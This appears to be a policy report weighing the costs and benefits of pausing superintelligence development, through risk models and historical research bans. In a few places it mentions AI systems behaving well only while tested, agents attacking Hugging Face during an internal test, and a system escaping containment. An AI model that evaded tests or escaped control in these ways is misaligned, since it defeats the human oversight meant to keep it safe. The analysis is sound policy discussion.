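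Other hazardous industries must meet strict safety standards, but not zero risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the limits in two of them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would mean an average of 8,000 deaths a year in a world of 8 billion, so a regulator might reasonably demand a stricter limit for superintelligence.

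A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software must produce one. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a similar duty for developers of high-risk AI, with regulators setting the acceptable level of risk.

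Nobody yet knows how to meet such a standard for the most advanced AI. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on, and recommend relying mainly on limits defined by what a model can do. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting training above a compute threshold without evidence of safety, but says that experts do not know how to provide it. If adopted today, that rule would effectively ban large training runs, though the ban would end if researchers learned how to show that a model is safe.

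Critics object that researchers can't solve the safety problem without building and testing advanced models. Belrose argued that theorising about AI before capable systems existed had led safety researchers into dead ends, though another participant replied that some of the early work had been right. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) acknowledges that watertight safety cases may be impossible before developers train very advanced models, but still recommends that a project stop at each of several thresholds until it can make a case for continuing.

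The critics' objection is strongest against a permanent research ban, which would require proof of safety while outlawing most of the research that could provide it. A staged rule partly avoids this problem because developers would only have to justify the next step. They might show that a somewhat larger model is safe to test in a sealed laboratory long before they could show that it is safe to release. This works only if the test can't cause a catastrophe, so the rule would have to stop development before models could plausibly escape such a laboratory.

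Current practice falls well short of this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on finished systems, whereas established safety-critical industries consider hazards throughout a system's life. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that few developers use safety cases and that experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI. It also cites a review of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented safeguards worked in the real world. Regulators could require those checks now, before anyone settles whether superintelligence can be safe.

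## What would a delay cost, and what would it buy?

Delaying superintelligence would be worthwhile if researchers reduced its danger fast enough to make up for the deaths and lost benefits in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent many of those deaths. The benefit of waiting is less certain, because nobody knows how dangerous superintelligence would be or how quickly research would make it safer. Models that weigh this benefit against the losses need estimates of both, unlike maximin, and their results can change a great deal with the assumptions.

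### When launching beats never launching

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only people alive today, and first asks whether superintelligence would increase their life expectancy.

Let *P* be the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, *L*₀ the average number of years people have left without it, and *L*₁ the number they would have if it went well. Launching now is better than never launching if

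(1 − *P*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, which means *P* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom puts *L*₀ at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For *L*₁, he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. People would then live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). The highest acceptable *P* is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

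This result depends heavily on assuming a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The rule compares launching now with never launching, so it is an argument against a permanent ban but not against a ten-year delay.

### How long to wait

Bostrom next supposes that safety research steadily reduces the risk. Waiting a little longer then has three effects on an average person:

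- They get a little more ordinary life.
- They might die before the launch and miss the long life that could follow.
- They face a lower risk when the launch comes.

Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. The three effects balance when

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

It is best to wait until the risk has fallen to this level and then launch. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the level is 19%. The formula gives these waiting times:

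| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are warranted when research makes AI safer at a moderate pace. If research makes AI safer very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it barely makes AI safer, waiting is pointless unless the risk is very high to begin with.

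Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences one at a time. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, his formulas give:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People value each later year 3% less | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, and each extra year matters less in a long life | 8.4 years | 21% |

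Discounting the future makes the best wait longer, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that superintelligence might add. The wait gets shorter if life after launch would be better, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years, because waiting would improve people's chances of reaching it.

The model probably overestimates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rates differ because Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying, but many people are young and unlikely to die soon. With a death rate of 0.8%, the best time to launch in the first example would be when the risk reached about 6%, not 19%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the right figure is somewhere in between.

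The best date also differs from person to person. In the same example, someone with 10 years left to live would want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward, because people who are old, ill or poor tend to have less to lose and more to gain.

### Why a late pause might achieve more than an early one

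Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a superintelligent system is ready, because researchers could then examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects safety research to progress very fast for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and much more slowly after that.

Suppose the risk is 20%, and research reduces it by 5% a year before the system exists but by 70% in the first year afterwards. A five-year pause now would cut the risk to about 15%, while a one-year pause once the system exists would cut it to 6%. In Bostrom's model, about 12% of people would die during the early pause and 2.5% during the late one. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of the model, speeding up AI development is worthwhile because it brings forward the stage when research reduces the risk fastest.

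The length of the late pause should also depend on what researchers find. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose researchers think a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 5% or 80%. If it passes three tests, they can be about 99% sure that the risk is 5%. If the two possible risks are instead 10% and 20%, three passes make them only 59% sure that it is 10%. The tests therefore help researchers identify extremely dangerous systems but are poor at distinguishing between moderate levels of risk. They would be even less useful if the system recognised them and behaved well only while researchers were watching.

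A more serious weakness in the case for a late pause is that, in the model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system in a laboratory is harmless. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any launch. A late pause is therefore better only if the laboratory can contain the system. If a superintelligence could escape while researchers were examining it, the windfall would come with much of the risk they hoped to avoid.

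Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to do safety work, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he acknowledges that any current lead is only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his model. The company would also have to stop when it had the most to gain by continuing.

Other developments could change the best date. If almost-superintelligent AI increased the risk of war or engineered pandemics, waiting would become more dangerous. An effective treatment for ageing would make waiting much less harmful. If the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive today could still expect to benefit. Supporters of a pause therefore have a good reason to exempt medical research and the narrower AI that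 assists it.

Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing seemed to go wrong, people might be less willing to stop later, when stopping would help more. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. And governments might keep extending a temporary pause even if they intended to end it.

### Who and what the calculation leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, a long-standing admirer of Bostrom's work, finds the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that most people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey for this, but it is a fair challenge to a model in which risks of 20% are acceptable.

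Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey suggests that there is no such majority in the United States, at least.

The most important omission is future generations. A year's delay would lose about 62 million lives at current death rates. If it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save, on average, 8 million of the 8 billion people alive today, which is too few to justify the delay. But if another 800 billion people could live in the future, the same reduction would save about 808 million lives on average and clearly justify the delay.

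Not everyone agrees that the absence of future people is a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely, but he deliberately left future generations out of his new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a preface to the online version, he tells readers not to fixate on the numbers and admits that he may never write the companion analysis. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom publish a provocative conclusion while disowning it whenever anyone objects.

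Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets *P* also stand for the share of people who die. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% another 1,400 years, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The simple rule would therefore favour the launch, though almost anyone would call it mass murder. A 97% chance of killing everyone gets the same score in the model, yet it is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

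Bostrom replied that the simple rule only identifies when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. He also says in the paper that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. This is a good defence of the simple rule, but the objection also applies to the later models, which still treat a 19% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 19% of humanity, or about 1.5 billion people.

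### Growth against the risk of extinction

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. An American would typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. Another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6 = 6% of yearly consumption, less than the 10% gain, so it is worth using. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12%, more than the gain, and nobody should use AI.

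As people become richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with *γ*. If a person's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to them when *γ* is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3.

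| *γ* | How long to use AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The parameter *γ* measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting in exchange for becoming 55 times richer. When it is 2 or more, a person's wellbeing has an upper limit, and people who already live comfortably have little to gain by risking their lives for more income. Poorer people would gain more and might reasonably accept a greater risk.

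In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when people adopt AI. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth would justify only a small risk. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. So the strongest argument for accepting the risk is medical, as it is for Bostrom.

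Jones also finds that giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI would only make people richer. But if AI would also lengthen lives, that extra weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

This result assumes that people must either adopt AI now or never have its benefits. If they could have the same medical benefits 20 years later at a tenth of the risk, future generations would lose almost nothing by waiting. Jones acknowledges that his analysis leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. His figures show what risk might be worth taking once further waiting no longer helps, so they don't support hurrying.

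### Whether slowing down could raise the total risk

A delay might not reduce the danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish between risk from having a technology and risk from developing it.

Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist. Suppose humanity must pass through a period with dangerous technology and poor defences, during which the chance of extinction is 0.1% each year. The total risk is about 9.5% if the period lasts a century, and about 4.9% if faster progress shortens it to 50 years. If progress stops altogether, the period never ends and extinction eventually becomes almost certain.

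Faster progress only helps if a safer period follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that one could, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model, risk first rises with technology and then falls, if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough (*γ* above 1). With one set of plausible numbers, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

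The result can change if the danger comes from development itself. Suppose developing a technology twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous. Development then takes half as long, so the total risk doubles. If each year were only twice as dangerous, speed would make no difference to the total. Stopping development completely would avoid this kind of risk.

Much of the worry about superintelligence seems to be of this second kind. If developers doubled their speed, the yearly danger could easily more than double, because they would have less time to test each system before using it to build the next. Existing AI is more like nuclear weapons, because people can keep misusing it throughout a pause. Better AI might help defend against that misuse, and Bostrom counts losing this help among the dangers of a pause.

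Trammell and Aschenbrenner also analyse a change in the speed of *all* technology. A pause on only frontier AI would still let researchers improve vaccines and computer security, which could make the world safer before more capable AI arrived. They accept that holding back a dangerous technology while advancing a protective one may work better than changing the speed of everything. They assume governments respond well to risk, and caution that bad policy could reverse the result. Their argument is therefore more persuasive against a general halt to technological progress than against a pause on frontier AI.

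### When people can't undo the harm

Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are partly irreversible.

Suppose a new kind of AI has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, and a 20% chance of doing permanent damage of 300. Adopting it immediately is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. If a year of testing would reveal whether it was safe, people could wait and adopt it only if it passed, which would be worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average.

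If people could withdraw a harmful system after a year, limiting the damage to 30, adopting it immediately would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting. The case for delay is therefore stronger for an open-weight release than for a chatbot that its developer can switch off.

In this example, waiting is valuable because people learn something before they commit. A ban that also prevented the tests would give up a year of benefits and leave people as uncertain as before.

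### Compute overhang

Critics of a pause often warn of compute overhang, in which chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while developers are barred from training larger models. When the pause ends, developers could use all the new hardware at once, and AI capabilities would jump. Better algorithms developed during the pause could have the same effect.

If the price of computing halves every two years, and better algorithms each year halve the computing needed to train a given model, a developer's budget would go 512 times as far after a six-year pause (8 times from cheaper chips, multiplied by 64 from better algorithms). A developer with $100 million could then train a model that would have cost about $51 billion before the pause. Bostrom fears that such a jump would be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first.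 In the worst case, a pause might last until people could run superintelligence on ordinary computers, where no government could control it.

One reply is that hardware would improve more slowly during a pause. Chip makers invest heavily because AI companies buy their products, and a ban on large training runs would remove part of that demand. But companies would keep buying chips to run existing models if they could still sell access to them. Halting the construction of data centres, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose, would therefore do more to prevent an overhang than only limiting training.

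Governments could also end the pause gradually. If the limit on training compute rose tenfold each year, developers would need almost three years to use up the 512-fold gain, and researchers could test each generation along the way. This requires governments that can keep enforcing a limit after the original pause ends and adjust it as algorithms improve.

Some supporters of a ban would restrict research to avoid an overhang. In the example, better algorithms account for most of the jump. Without them, the gain would be 8-fold, less than one tenfold step. So the danger of an overhang is a good argument against a long pause on training that leaves algorithm research unrestricted, but it can also be an argument for restricting that research.

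### Whether safety research needs frontier models

A pause would achieve little if safety researchers could only make progress by studying more advanced AI. Bostrom's idea of a safety windfall and Amodei's criticism of the 2023 pause letter both depend partly on that premise.

Researchers still have much to learn about the models they already have. For example, they still can't fully explain the attack on Hugging Face. A pause at the present level of capability would let them work on such questions for years without a new model making their results out of date every few months. Security work often doesn't need a better model either, as Anthropic's six-week delay showed.

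The benefit would probably shrink as the pause went on. Researchers would answer the easier questions first, and some methods that worked on existing models would fail on more capable ones. A pause might therefore improve safety a lot in its first year or two but very little in its tenth. After that, researchers could learn more if a staged rule allowed one somewhat more capable model than if they waited another year.

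A restriction on AI research would need careful drafting to avoid blocking safety research, which often requires training models, changing them and working out how they function. The same discoveries can also help developers make AI more capable.

### Which assumptions favour delay

| Model | Delay is worthwhile if | Delay is not worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's simple rule (launch now or never) | The risk is above 97%, or above 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | The risk is lower, and only people alive today count |
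| Bostrom's model with safety progress | The risk is high and research reduces it reasonably fast | The risk is already low, or research hardly reduces it |
| Bostrom's model with a late pause | Researchers learn most from the finished system and can contain it | The system could escape during testing, or waiting has become very dangerous |
| Jones's models (use AI or refuse it) | Extra consumption quickly loses its value and AI would not lengthen lives | AI would greatly lengthen lives and people could not get the same benefit more safely later |
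| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models | Rushed development causes most of the danger, or governments respond badly to risk | Most of the danger comes from staying at a risky level of technology |
| Acemoglu and Lensman's model | The harm is hard to reverse | People can easily undo the harm |

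## What happened when research or technology was restricted before?

Past restrictions on research have mostly held when few people could do the forbidden work, little money depended on it, and others could tell when someone broke the rules. Training a frontier AI model has some of these features, but AI research as a whole has almost none of them. Most earlier restrictions covered only particular experiments or uses and left scientists free to study the rest of their field.

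### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, which they called recombinant DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how a colleague warned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, that tumour genes from a virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he paused his experiments.

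In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as giving self-copying pieces of DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as combining such DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories, but Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone complied.

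The full moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with 16 journalists watching, and agreed over some objections to resume most of the work under strict rules. They kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. Riskier experiments required stronger physical barriers, such as airlocks, and bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money.

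Researchers at the University of California broke the guidelines within a year. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that they had put a rat insulin gene into bacteria not yet certified for such work. They said they destroyed the result when they realised their error. They then repeated the experiment with approved materials and announced their success without mentioning the breach. Other scientists grew suspicious because a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar experiments.

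Berg credits the scientists' initiative with winning public trust and avoiding restrictive laws. He also reports that hundreds of millions of later experiments caused no documented harm to public health. The episode is good evidence that scientists will stop briefly when leading colleagues ask them to, but it offers little support for the idea that stopping prevents disasters, because the danger turned out to be small.

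Some scientists resented even a short delay. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued at an earlier meeting in 1973 that safety precautions would slow cancer research and that scientists who believed in that research should accept some risk.

Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions on AI research. Berg doubted that the method would work on later controversies, because economic interests and entrenched opposition make agreement much harder. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA during the moratorium, but Genentech, which commercialized the technique, was not founded until 1976. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter were also proposing to stop their own work, whereas no leading AI laboratory paused after the 2023 open letter.

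### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes a germ deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 two teams produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

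In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Officials checked compliance by reviewing the grants, so the pause did not apply to laboratories with private or foreign funding. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later let 10 of them continue.

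Researchers do not seem to have openly defied the pause, but people still argue about what it covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not apply to a grant for bat coronavirus research, part of which took place in Wuhan. Critics have since argued that the pause was meant to stop exactly this kind of work.

When the US government lifted its pause on funding some gain-of-function research in December 2017, it introduced a review procedure for dangerous experiments, but officials reviewed only a handful of projects under it. A broader policy was due to begin in May 2025, but President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. More than ten years after the first pause, the government still had no settled rule about which experiments were too dangerous to fund. Legislators who restricted AI research would similarly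 have to decide which research was too dangerous to allow.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Britain made it a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The United States has no federal ban, though some states have their own. These bans have no end date, and governments enforce them mainly through their control of fertility clinics and hospitals. In 2002 the company Clonaid claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and nobody has proved such a birth since.

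The bans on human cloning were easier to maintain because cloning often fails and few people want it. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two surviving babies. Few parents would accept those odds, and most people who need help having children have better options, such as ordinary fertility treatment.

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. A 1997 European treaty forbade it, Chinese rules from 2003 barred clinics from implanting edited embryos, and an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to go ahead. *Trust in Science* points out that scientists approached the subject much as they had recombinant DNA, with informal talks, then a published appeal, then a conference.

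In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. He had broken the rules and used forged ethics documents. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, but none stopped him. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

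*Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* likens He Jiankui, whose experiments produced three gene-edited children, to Martin Cline, an American doctor who attempted gene therapy on two patients with an inherited blood disease after his university's review board had refused permission. Cline treated one patient in Israel and the other in Italy, and he lost all his federal research funding. Each man trusted his own judgement over the rules, and the penalties came too late to prevent the experiments. The ban on heritable editing has still kept the practice out of ordinary medicine. Society can survive a breach that results in three edited children, but if a single uncontrollable AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a ban on building one would have to work much better.

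Institutions can also outlast the danger they were set up to manage. By the early 1980s, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, so the NIH committee overseeing it had less to do. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts how a working group then proposed that the committee review the first transfers of genes into patients. This was a sensible use of experienced people, but it is also a reason to write an end date or a condition for ending into a pause on AI, rather than rely on the regulator to shut itself down.

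### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has forbidden countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons since March 1975, with no end date. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that the treaty has 188 member states and that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it took effect. The treaty has no system for checking compliance, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify when the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

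Imperiale and Casadevall call the treaty a remarkable achievement, but they leave out its worst known breach. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, set up a secret organisation called Biopreparat at about the time the treaty took effect. Biopreparat worked on weapons such as plague and smallpox under the cover of civilian research, and the whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

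A major power hid an enormous violation of the treaty for about 15 years. The absence of biological attacks is encouraging, but the treaty may be only part of the reason. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and a country with nuclear weapons had little use for a disease that might spread back to its own people. A government might find superintelligence much harder to give up.

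### Nuclear test bans

Nuclear explosions are far easier to detect than secret laboratories. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing voluntarily in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the next month set off the largest bomb in history. In 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which has no end date and forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could check the others by sampling the air for radioactive material, and all three kept to the treaty, apart from some radioactive leaks from underground tests. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

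The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop countries from developing better bombs. They moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A cap on training compute could likewise push developers towards better algorithms.

A second treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would forbid underground tests as well. It has not come into force, because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. Most countries have respected it anyway. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon, and a worldwide network of sensors picked up all six of its explosions. The older nuclear powers were able to stop testing because they had data from some 2,000 earlier tests and could simulate explosions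 on computers.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT was close to an experiment in withdrawing AI from the public. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over the way OpenAI collected personal data, and lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. The ban did not restrict research or training, and it covered only one product, so Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

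Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, estimated how Italy's ban affected programmers' work. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban with the first four after it. They estimated the ban's effect by subtracting the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. This assumes that, without the ban, Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as those in the other countries.

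Italy's ban on ChatGPT had no significant effect on the overall amount or quality of Italian programmers' output, but it did reduce the routine work of closing "issues" (reported bugs or requests). On an average day about 1.4% of users closed an issue, and the ban cut this by 0.45 percentage points, or roughly a third. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong, or it may have distracted them.

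Many Italians looked for a way round the ban at once. Virtual private networks (VPNs) can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that searches for them were 52 points higher on Google's index on the first working day than they would have been without the ban, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. Searching for a VPN is not the same as using one to reach ChatGPT, but the rise in Tor use is also consistent with people trying to get round the ban.

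*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early draft of the 2024 paper, used data on about 8,000 programmers and found no significant change in its broader measures of output. The chance of publishing a finished version of a program halved for two days, but only among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation. People sometimes cite this as a much more dramatic result, that the ban halved Italian programmers' output. The 2024 paper replaces the draft.

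A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most productivity, the reverse of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

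The longer period is an advantage because software projects take weeks and the earlier study covered only the first few days. But the 6.4% is an average over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them had been using it, each would have had to lose about 26% of their output to produce that average, which seems a lot when other AI tools were still available. The ban probably reduced programmers' average output by between nothing and a few per cent.

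Neither study is a good guide to how disruptive a ban would be now. ChatGPT was four months old and often wrong when Italy restricted it, and few businesses depended on it. Losing the models of late 2026 for a year would be far more disruptive, and people would have a stronger reason to evade the ban. Italy's experience is more useful as an example of a short, conditional restriction on access that got a large company to respond within a month.

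### How AI compares

| Restricted activity | People or groups able to do it | Commercial value | Chance that others notice a violation | Substitutes | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA work | A small field, mostly with one funder | Low at first, later very high | Moderate | Safer bacteria and other experiments | Divided, but most accepted caution |
| Gain-of-function research | Few laboratories | Low | Good for public grants, poor elsewhere | Safer studies of the same viruses | Divided |
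| Human cloning and heritable editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low | Poor until someone announces a birth | Ordinary fertility treatment | Broad |
| Biological weapons | Many states | None, but some military value | Poor | Other weapons | Broad |
| Nuclear tests | A few states | None, but high military value | Very good | Underground tests, then simulation | Broad on fallout |
| AI research | Many thousands of people | Very high | Poor | Work in secret or in another country | Divided |
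| Large-scale AI training | A few companies and states | Very high | Fairly good | Smaller runs and better algorithms | Divided |

Like nuclear testing, large-scale AI training is something few organisations can afford, and the data centres it needs are hard to hide. But a training run is harder to identify than a nuclear explosion. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, warns that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

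AI research is more like biological weapons research, because a small group can do it in an ordinary building and the work looks much the same whatever its purpose. Some of it doesn't even need a laboratory. The nearest precedent for restricting research of that kind may be cryptography, the science of secret codes. Scher and colleagues note that American export law treated cryptographic techniques as military goods until 1996. The controls slowed their commercial use, but in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Officials investigated him for about three years and brought no charges.

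AI differs most from the earlier cases in its commercial value. The NIH could restrain American biologists because it paid them, but private investors pay for frontier AI, so a government could not stop it by withholding grants. Korzekwa looked for cases in which people passed up a valuable technology. One was geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth as much. But he concedes that it isn't clear who could have collected the money, which he considers the main reason to doubt that anyone was strongly tempted. AI companies can charge for what they build, and by early 2023 Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI.

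Agreement among scientists can restrain research without a law, but it works best early. Climate scientists avoided studying geoengineering for decades. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a respected atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it, and two years later the number of geoengineering papers had risen more than twentyfold. Korzekwa doubts that a similar taboo could take hold in AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field.

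A ban on using a technology can also slow its development. The cost of building nuclear power plants fell with experience until about 1970, when stricter rules and public opposition reduced construction and costs began to rise. Limits on releasing AI models might likewise deprive developers of income and experience, though they would lose less if they kept using the models internally.

### Why the famous cases may mislead

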